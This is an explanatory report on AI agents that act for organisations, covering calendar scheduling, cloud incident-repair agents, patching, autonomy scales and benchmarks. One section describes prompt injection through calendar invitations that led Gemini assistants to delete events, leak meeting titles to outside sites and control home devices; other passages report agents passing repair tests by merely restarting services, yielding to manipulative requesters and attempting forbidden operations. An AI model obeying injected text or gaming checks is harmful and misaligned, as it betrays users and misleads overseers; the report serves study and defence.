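# AI agents that act for a whole organisation: calendars, infrastructure monitoring and patching

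## What changes when an AI system acts for an organisation

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text, as a chatbot does, but also carries out tasks by calling tools and changing other systems. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) dates the shift from chatbots to agents to the last couple of years, when AI products began to run code, manage files and finish jobs that span several applications. People oversee these products less closely, which leaves more room for an agent to misread what the user wanted. Organisations now use agents on systems that many people share, such as calendars, tools that monitor and repair online services, and software that updates and restarts computers. Microsoft (2026) reports that by November 2026 organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a product for tracking agents that it launched that May. The count includes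 agents of every kind, so it doesn't show how many can change anything that matters to more than one person.

### Advice and action

Suppose an assistant tells an employee that her laptop needs a restart and suggests doing it tonight. She knows a long calculation is still running, so she waits until morning. If an agent reaches the same conclusion about every computer in the company, it might restart 20,000 machines tonight. Its reasoning may be just as good, and tonight may be the right time for most of the machines. But some of them are running long calculations too, and nobody who knows about those has had a chance to object.

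A restart, or reboot, stops every program on a computer and loads the operating system again. Companies usually restart all their machines because of a patch, a change to installed software that fixes a flaw, often one that attackers could use. Some patches take effect only after a reboot. The 20,000 machines are the company's fleet, all the computers it manages together. The agent can restart them with a single instruction to a control plane, the software through which administrators configure many machines or accounts from one place. Microsoft's Intune is a control plane for laptops and other devices, and Microsoft's *Remediations* describes how administrators use it to send out scripts that fix common faults before users notice them. Control planes are older than AI agents, and a careless administrator could always restart a whole fleet by mistake. With an agent, software also chooses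 when to use the control plane and for what purpose.

An AI agent acts in a loop. It observes the current state of things, such as an alert or a tool's output, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide the next step (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*). An ordinary script also acts without asking anyone, but it does the same thing every time. An agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra computing capacity another, depending on what it found. This makes it more useful than a script, but harder to check in advance. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but has yet to put firm bounds on their authority.

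The two restarts differ in whose agreement counts. The employee agrees by pressing the button. In the fleet case, the company agreed for everyone when an administrator switched the agent on. The company, not the people who use the laptops, is the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for). This is not improper, since employers maintain staff computers without asking each time. But it removes a check, because the person who could have consented also knew about the calculation.

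They also differ in permissions. The employee has rights over one laptop, while an agent that restarts a fleet needs rights over the whole fleet. Microsoft describes two ways to give an agent access. The agent can act for a signed-in user, within that user's permissions, or as an application with nobody signed in, which suits overnight work. Some products combine the two. According to Microsoft, its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs cloud services, first tries its own account. If that account lacks the necessary rights, the agent can temporarily use those of an administrator who authorises it.

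Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. A technician restarting laptops by hand can stop when the first one fails to start again, but a control plane may have delivered the instruction to thousands of machines before the first complaint arrives. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can also build on its own mistake by taking further actions based on the first wrong one. A reboot can't be undone, and users lose any work they hadn't saved.

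Errors are also harder to notice. The employee sees at once if her laptop fails to start, but at two in the morning nobody is using most of the fleet. Even during working hours, the people affected may not know that software made the decision. When Microsoft's Copilot moves a meeting in Outlook, the other participant receives an ordinary update, and Microsoft acknowledges that attendees will not know that Copilot made the change. Someone who finds the new time odd will probably assume that a colleague chose it.

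*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, makes the same distinction between advice and action. Chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, while agents can cause harm directly.

### Four functions and five roles

Engineers had finer terms than "automatic" for these differences long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces most later scales of automation to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles from a distance. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from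 fully manual to fully automatic. The assistant that recommends a restart automates the gathering, the analysis and part of the choice. The fleet agent also automates the rest of the choice and carries out the action.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate. Their main test is how a given arrangement affects the performance of the people who work with it because, they argue, automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Reliability and the harm from a wrong action are secondary tests. That order looks doubtful for a fleet, since one wrong action can do very great harm however well the operators perform.

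*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it work without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five roles the user can play. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the fleet restart.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The fleet restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An administrator picks the machines and the hour, and the agent drafts the command |
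| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The administrator handles the finance department while the agent handles the other offices |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies knowledge and preferences while the agent leads | The agent draws up a schedule and asks which teams work at night |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent cannot go on alone, for want of a password or a sign-off | The agent finishes the schedule and waits for a yes |
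| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The administrator learns of the restarts from the log |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by describing one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and computer, at all five levels. An agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy, however capable it is, and a mediocre agent can safely have a lot if its job is small and well defined. Role names are safer to use than level numbers, because other scales use the numbers differently. Among the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, one has the AI as a collaborator at level 3, and another has the user as a consultant at that level.

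Three Microsoft products show where real tasks fall on the two scales. The descriptions come from Microsoft's own documentation, so they cover how the products should behave but not how often they succeed.

In the calendar rescheduling already mentioned, a user turns on the option for a one-to-one meeting and may mark acceptable days and times. If she later accepts another event for the same hour, Copilot moves the meeting to the free time nearest the original. All four functions are automatic, although Copilot chooses the new time by something close to a fixed rule. The user is an observer or close to one. She learns of the change from a notification, but she set the limits beforehand and can move the meeting again afterwards. Copilot stops rescheduling a meeting after moving it five times, on the assumption that it is probably not a priority.

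For monitoring, Microsoft gives the example of an alert at 3:47 in the morning about a service that is running short of memory. Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), investigates alone. It finds that memory use is at 94% and has been rising for two hours, checks whether anyone has recently changed the software, and retrieves a record of a similar fault that a restart resolved. It then proposes a restart. In the product's Review mode, the engineer acts as an approver, and the agent restarts the service only after the engineer agrees. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts it immediately, and the engineer, who may be asleep, is an observer.

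Patching is the least automated of the three tasks. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent in Intune collects known flaws across an organisation's Windows devices, ranks them by measures such as severity and the number of devices exposed, and writes step-by-step instructions for an administrator to carry out. Microsoft has offered the agent as a preview to a limited group of customers, and an administrator must start each run by hand. Gathering and analysis are automatic, the choice of what to do is partly automatic, and execution is manual, which makes the administrator an operator. Nobody can pause or stop a run once it has begun, which matters little while the agent only writes instructions but would be alarming if it installed patches.

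### Autonomy and reach

Both scales concern the agent and whoever is in charge of it. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that issued the initial request, which excludes the meeting's other participant and the owners of the 20,000 laptops. Including them requires a separate measure, the agent's reach, which is the set of machines, accounts and people that its permissions allow it to affect. Reach sets the maximum blast radius, meaning the machines, data and people that one action can harm.

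According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent has separate controls for whether it asks before acting (run modes) and what it can touch (permissions), and it must satisfy both before it can act. It starts with read-only access. An administrator can then let it change a single resource, a group of resources, or everything in a subscription, which may hold a large part of a company's cloud systems. Changing the run mode does not change these permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for agents with the same separation, so that permission to take part in an action does not settle how independently the agent may proceed.

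A fully autonomous agent may affect only one person's calendar. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* lets a user give standing instructions, such as always accepting a manager's invitations when the hour is free, and Copilot follows them without asking again. A mistake makes one person miss a meeting or attend a useless one. An agent that must wait for approval, however, may affect every server in a subscription. Microsoft says Intune's Device Offboarding Agent searches an organisation's records for devices that look out of date and needs an administrator's approval before removing any. A careless approval could cut off many people who are still using their computers. Low autonomy protects them only if the administrator checks carefully, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without looking.

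Feng and colleagues describe something close to reach, which they call agency. It is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools an agent has. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. However, the number of tools is not a measure of reach, because an agent whose only tool is the restart command may be able to restart 20,000 machines, while an agent with fifty tools may work on one laptop.

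Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that greater autonomy does not always mean greater risk. It analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on the health of systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Deploying bug fixes and patches to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Anthropic published these groups because they were extreme in autonomy or risk, so they cannot establish a general trade-off between the two. But ranking these three kinds of work by autonomy would put patching last, even though it scored highest for risk.

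Anthropic's overall figures are reassuring. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But these figures also don't account for how much each call affects. A call that restarts a fleet of servers counts the same as one that corrects a line of code. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are usually easy to undo.

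Autonomy can also vary within a single agent. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent seeks approval for changes to cloud infrastructure, but it sends emails and posts messages without asking unless the customer adds further controls. Microsoft recommends Review mode for faults in live services, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous mode, so a team that never checks the setting becomes an observer. Staufer and colleagues found a related pattern in the 13 business platforms in their index. People act as operators or collaborators while designing an agent, but once deployed it often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with nobody taking part in the task. Four of the 30 products in the full index run autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them, even though an off-switch is the only control Feng and colleagues give the observer.

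### Why organisations delegate

Organisations turn to AI agents mainly because of the volume of work. Panchal (2026) writes in *AI agents in IT service management and cloud operations* that IT departments must handle more requests, alerts and questions about costs with the same number of staff, though Panchal heads a firm in the business and has an interest in making that claim. The number of flaws to patch is also growing, and Microsoft (2026) warns that AI-driven vulnerabilities could expose gaps faster than the best teams can close them.

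In Microsoft's account of the manual routine, an engineer spends five minutes finding a fault and another ten clicking through menus to fix it. At 3:47 in the morning, somebody has to wake up first. An agent that waits for approval saves the ten minutes but still needs a person awake to approve the fix. Only an agent that acts without approval lets the engineer sleep, which is a strong reason for engineers to move from approving fixes to observing them at night, when the fewest people would notice a mistake. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most companies want IT operations that run themselves, but 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

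## Managing calendars for many people

A sales director gets an email from a customer who wants an hour with her this week, and she tells an AI agent to arrange it. The agent works out who must attend, how long the meeting should last and which calendar it belongs in. *Gemini y Google Calendar en la empresa* (Fernandez, 2026) explains, based on Google's help pages, that Google's Gemini assistant puts a new event in the user's default calendar unless the request names another. A meeting can therefore end up in the wrong calendar.

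The agent then reads free and busy times. It can usually see when colleagues within the company are busy, but often not why. It normally can't see the customer's calendar, so it has to propose times and wait for a reply. Colleagues' calendars are also only a rough guide, since an empty hour may be someone's only time for lunch. According to Microsoft, when Copilot checks whether a meeting needs rescheduling, it counts events marked Busy or Out of Office as clashes and ignores tentative ones.

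Next the agent applies preferences and rules. Some are fixed, such as no meetings before nine. Some are standing instructions from the user, and the agent has to infer others from what she accepted in the past. It discards the impossible slots and ranks the rest. Copilot's rule of taking the nearest free time is predictable but may give a poor result. An agent that also considers how much the customer matters may choose better, but the director will find its choices harder to predict.

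Finally, the agent writes and sends the invitation. In classic Outlook, Copilot finds a time, books a room, drafts an agenda and invites the attendees, according to a notice to administrators reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The calendar system then updates every attendee's calendar and usually emails the attendees. Fernandez warns that a change can reach guests' calendars without an email, so they learn of it only if they check.

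### What calendar agents do without asking

Some products only make suggestions for the user to accept. Google's *Use Help me schedule to easily set up a meeting time* (2025) explains that Gmail shows a button when it detects that a user is trying to arrange a time, and Gemini proposes slots after she clicks it. This first worked only for two people, but Google's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026) describes its extension to groups. GadgetBond's *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini* (2026) reports that Gemini suggests times and attendees in Google Chat, and the user schedules the meeting with one click. The Gemini app can also change and cancel events on request. Fernandez advises companies to let it handle searches and appointments without guests, but to check any change that affects other people.

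Copilot's standing instructions go further. Microsoft says Copilot can accept or decline invitations, remove cancelled meetings, or "follow" a meeting, which keeps the user's hour free while telling the organiser that the user is interested. The user can review these actions afterwards. Calendar agents don't always do what users want. *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?* (Koskela, 2026) describes a problem that may have been peculiar to one user. In *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), a tester explicitly told Outlook's agent not to double-book, but it still did. These are single experiences, so they don't show how common such failures are.

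Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks, shows a preview and waits for approval before scheduling a meeting, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. The user can tell it not to ask again, but only for the current conversation.

Autopilot, which works around the clock and can book meetings for a group, gives administrators more control. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* explains that they decide who can have it and whether it can act without individual approval. One setting could therefore leave many users watching the agent's actions instead of approving them. Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Autopilot began to reach early-access customers on 17 November 2026. Google has a similar agent that works across its own office software, Slack and Microsoft 365, but Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new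 role to fill at work* that only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it in October.

Administrators have less precise control over the other features. Google turns Gemini on in Calendar by default. An administrator can turn it off, but users can still reach Calendar data through Gemini in another app. Copilot's scheduling in classic Outlook is also on by default for licensed users, and a company that doesn't want it has to remove their licences. By contrast, each user must enable standing instructions, which come with no new administrator controls, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Introducing Calendar Agentic capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

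### Consent from one user or access to everyone

An agent such as Cowork acts with one user's consent and within her permissions. But she organises many meetings, and when the agent changes one of them, the change goes to everyone she invited, even though they never agreed to the agent's involvement.

Alternatively, an administrator can authorise a program once for the whole organisation. Google calls this domain-wide delegation, and it lets the program act as any user in the company. Microsoft's equivalent is an application permission. A company might want this for an agent that rearranges hundreds of meetings when a building closes, since asking every employee to consent would take too long. But the same permission may also give the agent access to the calendars of the chief executive and the personnel department. Administrators can limit it to particular accounts, in line with least privilege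 (giving each program only the permissions its task needs).

With either kind of access, an agent can change other people's calendars. Organisation-wide access also lets it read calendars that their owners have not shared with the person instructing it, and change meetings that this person did not organise.

### Moving a meeting of twelve

Suppose the customer can come only on Tuesday at ten, when the director holds a planning meeting with eleven colleagues. She asks the agent to move the planning meeting. On Wednesday at two, nine of the twelve are free. The other three have separate meetings with people from outside the group: a one-to-one, a meeting of four and a meeting of five.

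If the agent moves those as well, it will have moved four meetings and changed 23 calendar entries (12 + 2 + 4 + 5) because of one customer's request. The changes affect 20 employees, eight of whom have nothing to do with the planning meeting. If the agent moves the meeting of five to an hour when one member is due to interview a job applicant, it will have another conflict to resolve.

Thursday at four might have been a better time for the meeting. Eleven of the twelve people are free then, and the twelfth has blocked the hour for paperwork she would gladly do another day. But the agent can see only that she is busy, so it would have to ask her, or any agent that manages her calendar, whether she can move the paperwork.

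Copilot's automatic rescheduling can't start this chain, because it stops managing a meeting when a second attendee joins. An agent that handles group meetings needs a different limit. For example, it could move the planning meeting but ask a person before displacing anything else.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents deal with such knock-on moves. Five agents, each with a 16-slot calendar, had to schedule five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. They could exchange messages but couldn't see one another's calendars. Moving an existing entry carried a penalty, and the researchers calculated the schedule with the lowest total penalty for each of 90 tasks.

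In the half of the tasks where every move was equally disruptive, the seven language models scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings. Where some moves were more disruptive than others, they scheduled 77% to 84%, and differed more in the disruption they caused. On a scale where one move counted for 1 to 3 points of disruption, GPT-5.4 Mini caused an average of 1.49 points more than necessary per game, compared with 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick. Different models played in the same games, so each model's score depends partly on the others. AI companies have since released stronger models.

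Ordinary software did better at booking meetings. In one fixed procedure, the participants told the organiser how inconvenient each slot would be, and the organiser picked the least inconvenient one for the group. This booked every meeting with two messages each and little unnecessary disruption. A company that already holds everyone's calendar could use a procedure like this to choose the time, and a language model to interpret the request and write the invitation.

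### Whose wishes count

Choosing the slot with the least total inconvenience means counting everyone's inconvenience equally. This is a reasonable starting point for colleagues, but if the same person always has the most flexible week, she will always have to move. Putting senior staff first is more predictable, but it shifts the burden onto junior staff even when they have better reasons for keeping their time. An agent can't settle this from the calendar, so the company has to give it a rule, and the twelve people should know what it is.

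Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* assumes instead that an agent owes its user the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. In its calendar test, an assistant negotiates a meeting with another agent whose preferences are the reverse of the user's. At least three slots are free for both, and the assistant scores 1 for booking the best of them for the user and 0 for booking the best for the other side. The four models tested almost always booked a meeting but scored below 0.5 on average. Telling them explicitly to work for the user helped, raising GPT-5.4's score by 0.21.

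Microsoft still classed more than half of the calendar tasks as good in both outcome and process, and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. The averages were low, so many of the good outcomes probably only just passed the halfway mark. The test is also a poor guide to what an employer should want. When two colleagues have exactly opposite preferences and the company values their time equally, it has no reason to care which of them gets the better slot. An agent's loyalty to its user matters more when the other side is a customer or supplier, or is acting in bad faith. In a further test with manipulative requesters, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused, and outcomes for users got substantially worse.

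Agents also struggle to learn what one person wants. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models a year of clashing invitations for each of ten invented employees, 1,040 decisions in all. In the main test, the agent had to accept one of five meetings, following priorities that it could learn only from earlier decisions. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 80% for random choice, but it made only about 9% fewer errors in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model to keep and update written notes on each user's priorities, which cut the average error rate by 55% compared with the best alternative. However, the invented employees follow consistent principles, which real employees may not.

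### What a calendar gives away

A meeting's title can disclose an illness, a dismissal or a planned takeover. Free and busy times reveal less, but colleagues may still suspect medical treatment if an employee is unavailable every Thursday at three, or redundancies if the heads of finance and personnel suddenly block the same afternoon with an outside lawyer. An agent can also disclose a secret by being helpful, for example by explaining in the invitation why a meeting had to move.

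Zou and colleagues gave some calendar entries sensitive descriptions, such as a first appointment at a clinic for eating disorders. The agents had instructions not to share such details with people outside the event, and the researchers found no case of an agent doing so. But the agents did reveal when their users were busy, which is hard to avoid when arranging a meeting. A fixed procedure tuned for privacy revealed nothing by the researchers' measure, but it booked fewer than half of the meetings.

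Agents sometimes withhold information that would help the others. GPT-5.4 Mini disclosed relatively little. It mentioned its own difficulties or constraints in 6.3% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models, and it shared the burden of moving meetings least evenly. The other agents couldn't spare someone whose difficulty they didn't know about. A good compromise is for an agent to say that a slot would be hard to move but keep the reason private. An agent can also be both discreet and fair. When some meetings were harder to move than others, Llama 4 Maverick disclosed the least and had the most even burden.

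### Instructions hidden in invitations

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in the course of its work and wrongly treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts it should obey. Calendars are exposed because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send an invitation, and some calendar settings display it before the employee responds. When the employee later asks an assistant what is on this week, the assistant reads the stranger's text along with the other events.

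Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, examined 14 ways of exploiting this in Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They hid instructions in invitations, emails and shared files, using only their own accounts. Most of the attacks began when the user did something routine, such as asking about upcoming meetings. The attacks made the assistant delete a calendar event, send the titles of six meetings to an outside website, start a video call and use connected household devices to open a window. For one of the 14, spreading disinformation, Nassi and colleagues relied on someone else's earlier demonstration.

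They rated each threat by combining its likelihood with its impact, using a method adapted from car security, and put 73% of the threats at high to critical risk, though their written list has ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. The ratings are high partly because the attacks needed little skill and no special equipment. They are the researchers' own judgements of the risk to private individuals, some of whom have many connected devices at home. A company's assistant would control fewer physical devices, but exposed meeting titles could do a company more harm. If the assistant has organisation-wide access, an invitation to one employee could also affect other people's calendars.

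Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. It said that it had tested these defences internally and deployed them before the researchers published. Google called the techniques theoretical, although they had worked on its live products. Nassi and colleagues estimated that their own proposed defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower, but they based this on rescoring how hard an attack would be and didn't attack the improved assistants. The defences make attacks harder, but they don't give the model a reliable way to distinguish a request from text it has looked up.

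### Errors that people can put right

Nassi and colleagues rated the harm from a deleted event as minor because the user can easily restore it. Most other calendar errors are also minor and easy to fix. Moving the planning meeting back to Tuesday takes a minute, and no data is lost. People also tend to notice these errors because they have to attend the meetings. If the agent picks an absurd hour, some of the twelve will complain well before the meeting. A server that an agent wrongly shuts down stops working at once, and may disrupt other services before anyone reads the alert.

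This protection depends on somebody looking in time. Everyone may miss a change made the evening before an early meeting if no email announces it. A user may never learn of an invitation that an agent declined, particularly if the sender takes the refusal as final. Some appointments can't simply be moved back, such as a court hearing, a medical appointment after a long wait, or a meeting for which people have already boarded a plane. One wrong move is easy to reverse, but if an agent with organisation-wide access rearranges 5,000 meetings overnight, people will start planning around the wrong times, and restoring the old calendar will then cause new clashes.

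Disclosure is the hardest harm to repair. On a five-step scale, Nassi and colleagues rated leaking meeting titles as severe, two steps above deleting an event. If a competitor learns from a meeting title which company the directors are planning to buy, an administrator can't undo the leak the way they could restore a deleted meeting.

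## Monitoring services and repairing faults

A failing online service turns customers away until somebody repairs it, so companies want agents that respond within minutes. In a demonstration by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, an agent investigates a service that has begun to return an unusual number of errors. Within four minutes, it traces the errors to a database that is rejecting some new data, and the rejections to a recent change in the service's code. It posts this explanation in the engineers' chat channel, identifies the code change, and suggests either undoing it or giving the database more capacity.

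### From alert to recovery

Engineers watch a service through metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are messages that programs write as they run, and a trace follows one request from service to service. A large online shop may run on dozens of small services, so the service that customers see failing may only be waiting for another. In AWS's example, metrics would show the errors rising, logs would contain the database's refusals, and traces would show which service was sending the data.

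Monitoring software checks these records against rules and raises an alert when a value crosses a threshold. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of repair agents, uses one rule that raises an alert when more than 10% of incoming requests fail for a minute. In an example from AWS, its agent recommends that the alarm on an important login system go off after 3 failures in five minutes instead of 15 in twenty. The tighter rule catches an outage sooner, but it may also wake an engineer for a disturbance that would have passed.

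The agent next groups the alerts into incidents. When a database rejects data, the order service may report errors, the checkout may slow down and the shop's front page may fail, all because of one fault. An agent that treats these as separate problems may attempt three repairs when one would be enough. It may also mistake two unrelated faults for one, because both can set off alerts in the same services. In Tian and colleagues' test, 39% to 76% of the alerts in each application could have come from more than one of the faults active at the time.

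An engineer locates the cause by following the errors back to the first component that went wrong and looking for anything that changed shortly before. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which mistakes in code and settings accounted for 39.5% of severe incidents, so recent changes are a sensible place to start. But if a surge of customers causes errors an hour after a software update, the engineer may wrongly blame the update.

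The choice of repair depends on the cause. A restart helps a program that has frozen or run out of memory, but in AWS's example the restarted program would run the same faulty code. Scaling, which means adding machines or capacity, would let the database accept the extra data but would not fix the code. A rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, would remove the fault along with anything useful in the same update. Reconfiguring works when the fault is in a setting, such as a wrong network address. Correcting the code is the longest-lasting repair, but it is also the slowest because somebody has to write, test and deploy the correction. It often makes sense to roll back first and correct the code the next day.

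Finally, someone has to check that the service has recovered. The end of an alert is weak evidence, because a restart can silence the alert while the fault remains. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that only kept restarting things could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier test, without fixing the fault. A better check is whether customers' requests succeed again and keep succeeding.

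Engineers record these steps for familiar faults in a runbook, a written or programmed procedure. A programmed runbook can restart a frozen service in seconds without any AI. Companies hope agents will handle faults that have no runbook.

### What the products do alone

According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) starts investigating automatically when a ticket or monitoring tool reports an incident. It examines metrics, logs, traces and recent changes, determines a cause and proposes a repair plan. It also groups related alarms. AWS says that this reduces repair times from hours to minutes, but supports the claim with examples rather than measurements.

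AWS's agent repairs a fault only after a person approves. It first states the exact operation, what it will change and how to reverse it, and afterwards it checks that the problem has gone. An administrator also has to switch on any actions that create or modify resources. These repairs are a recent addition, and AWS's *What's new* (2026) dates the documentation for them to 25 August.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week on two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, Takayama deleted the network rule that allowed an application to reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a repair plan but couldn't carry it out, because restoring such a rule was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, the network lacked a route. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application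 recovered. AWS also makes the agent refuse some operations, including deletions, even if a person approves them.

Microsoft gives its customers more freedom. It says Azure SRE Agent can perform any operation its permissions allow through Azure's command line, without approval if the customer chooses. Microsoft advises teams to start in Review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then let it act alone on the kinds of fault for which they consistently approve its proposals, though Microsoft recommends Review mode for security alerts. However, Microsoft also argues that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system manually.

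Approving a repair can also mean choosing between speed and safety. In a Microsoft demonstration, an application loses its connection to its database, and Azure SRE Agent offers three repairs. The fastest opens the database to public network access and allows connections from Azure services in general. A slower one allows connections only from the application's own addresses, and the slowest sets up a private connection. The agent labels the fastest option as suitable for restoring service quickly on systems that aren't live. The engineer approves it to get the service running again. In a real outage, an engineer under pressure might do the same and forget to restrict access later.

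Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of announcements, describes a preview for its Container Apps service in which the agent can only propose fixes and asks before it reads any data. The page also announces that the full agent can now investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, where a fault in an Azure application may have started. Giving an agent access to more logs adds a risk, because outsiders may be able to plant misleading text in them by sending a service messages that it records.

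### One problem at a time

Researchers have built several tests in which an agent works on a running system with a deliberate fault. Clark and colleagues criticise three of them. AIOpsLab divides each failure into four separate tasks, such as detecting it and locating it, although a real engineer uses what she learns in one step to guide the next. In both AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can see the program that causes the fault and could switch it off instead of repairing anything. MicroRemed relies on a tool that produces symptoms, such as lost network traffic, so the only true repair is to stop the tool. Tian and colleagues class ORCA-bench, a 2026 test of agents for on-call work, among tests that present a fixed incident through simulated tools or a recording. Such tests can assess a diagnosis but can't show how a live service responds to a repair.

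SREGym, Clark and colleagues' own test, has 90 problems on live applications. The applications run on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages programs across many machines. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and repair the system. A language model marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it. Its marks matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100. Software checks the repair by examining the system itself.

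Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had the best diagnosis rate, at 72.6%. Stratus, a research agent that can undo a failed repair and try again, had the best repair rate, at 78.5%. Both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code also had the best rate for doing both in the same run, with a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in 60.7% of runs.

These figures come from runs without distractions. When Clark and colleagues added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashed and restarted by itself, Claude Code's rate for the whole job fell to 53.7%. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. They tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

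The agents also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from the earlier tests. Claude Code completed 60.8% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2% of the new ones. In one, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk. Other problems involved overloads that sustain themselves. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, each request is then retried many times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has passed. No agent identified both the shortage and the setting that caused so many retries.

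An agent can repair a service without understanding what was wrong. After a wrong diagnosis, the agents still fixed 22% to 62% of the problems, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and sometimes they saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. Customers benefit from the repair even if the diagnosis was wrong, but a team that doesn't know why a repair worked can't tell whether the fault will return.

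### Sixty faults in an hour

In SREGym, the agent is told that something is wrong and can concentrate on that. On-call engineers have to notice problems themselves, sometimes while several things are failing. Tian and colleagues published SRE-Marathon in September 2026 to test agents under those conditions. They used two online shops, with 20 and 11 services, and a train-ticket system with 41. All three had simulated customers.

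The faults came from a catalogue of 700. Some were plausible code changes that passed the service's ordinary tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price and so rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. Others were wrong settings, or direct interference such as cutting a service off from the network. In each run, about sixty faults arrived over a nominal hour, at a rate that rose fourfold. No new faults arrived in the half hour after that. On average, around six faults were active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. The test software removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if it worked before then.

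An agent got a turn of up to 110 seconds every two minutes. It could read every alert so far and its own notes from earlier turns. It could then restart, scale or roll back a service, change its settings, or write and deploy corrected code.

Tian and colleagues scored every fault in three stages. An agent correlated a fault if it reported an incident containing at least one of the fault's alerts, with each incident counting for only one fault. It located the fault if it named exactly the right service and the faulty item, such as a piece of code or a setting. It repaired the fault if it took an action on an affected service and the system then recovered. The score for a run is:

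Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

N is the number of faults, and the sum runs over all of them. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent correlated it, b is 1 if the agent located it, and c is 1 if the agent repaired it; otherwise each is 0. Because the formula multiplies these values, locating a fault counts only if the agent also correlated it, and repairing it counts only if the agent did both. The variable d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise.

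Suppose a run has three faults. The agent only correlates the first, which earns 1/3. It correlates and locates the second, which earns 2/3, and completes all three stages for the third, which earns 1. The total is 2 out of 3, so the score is 66.7. One attempt at a forbidden action, even if the system blocks it, halves the score to 33.3.

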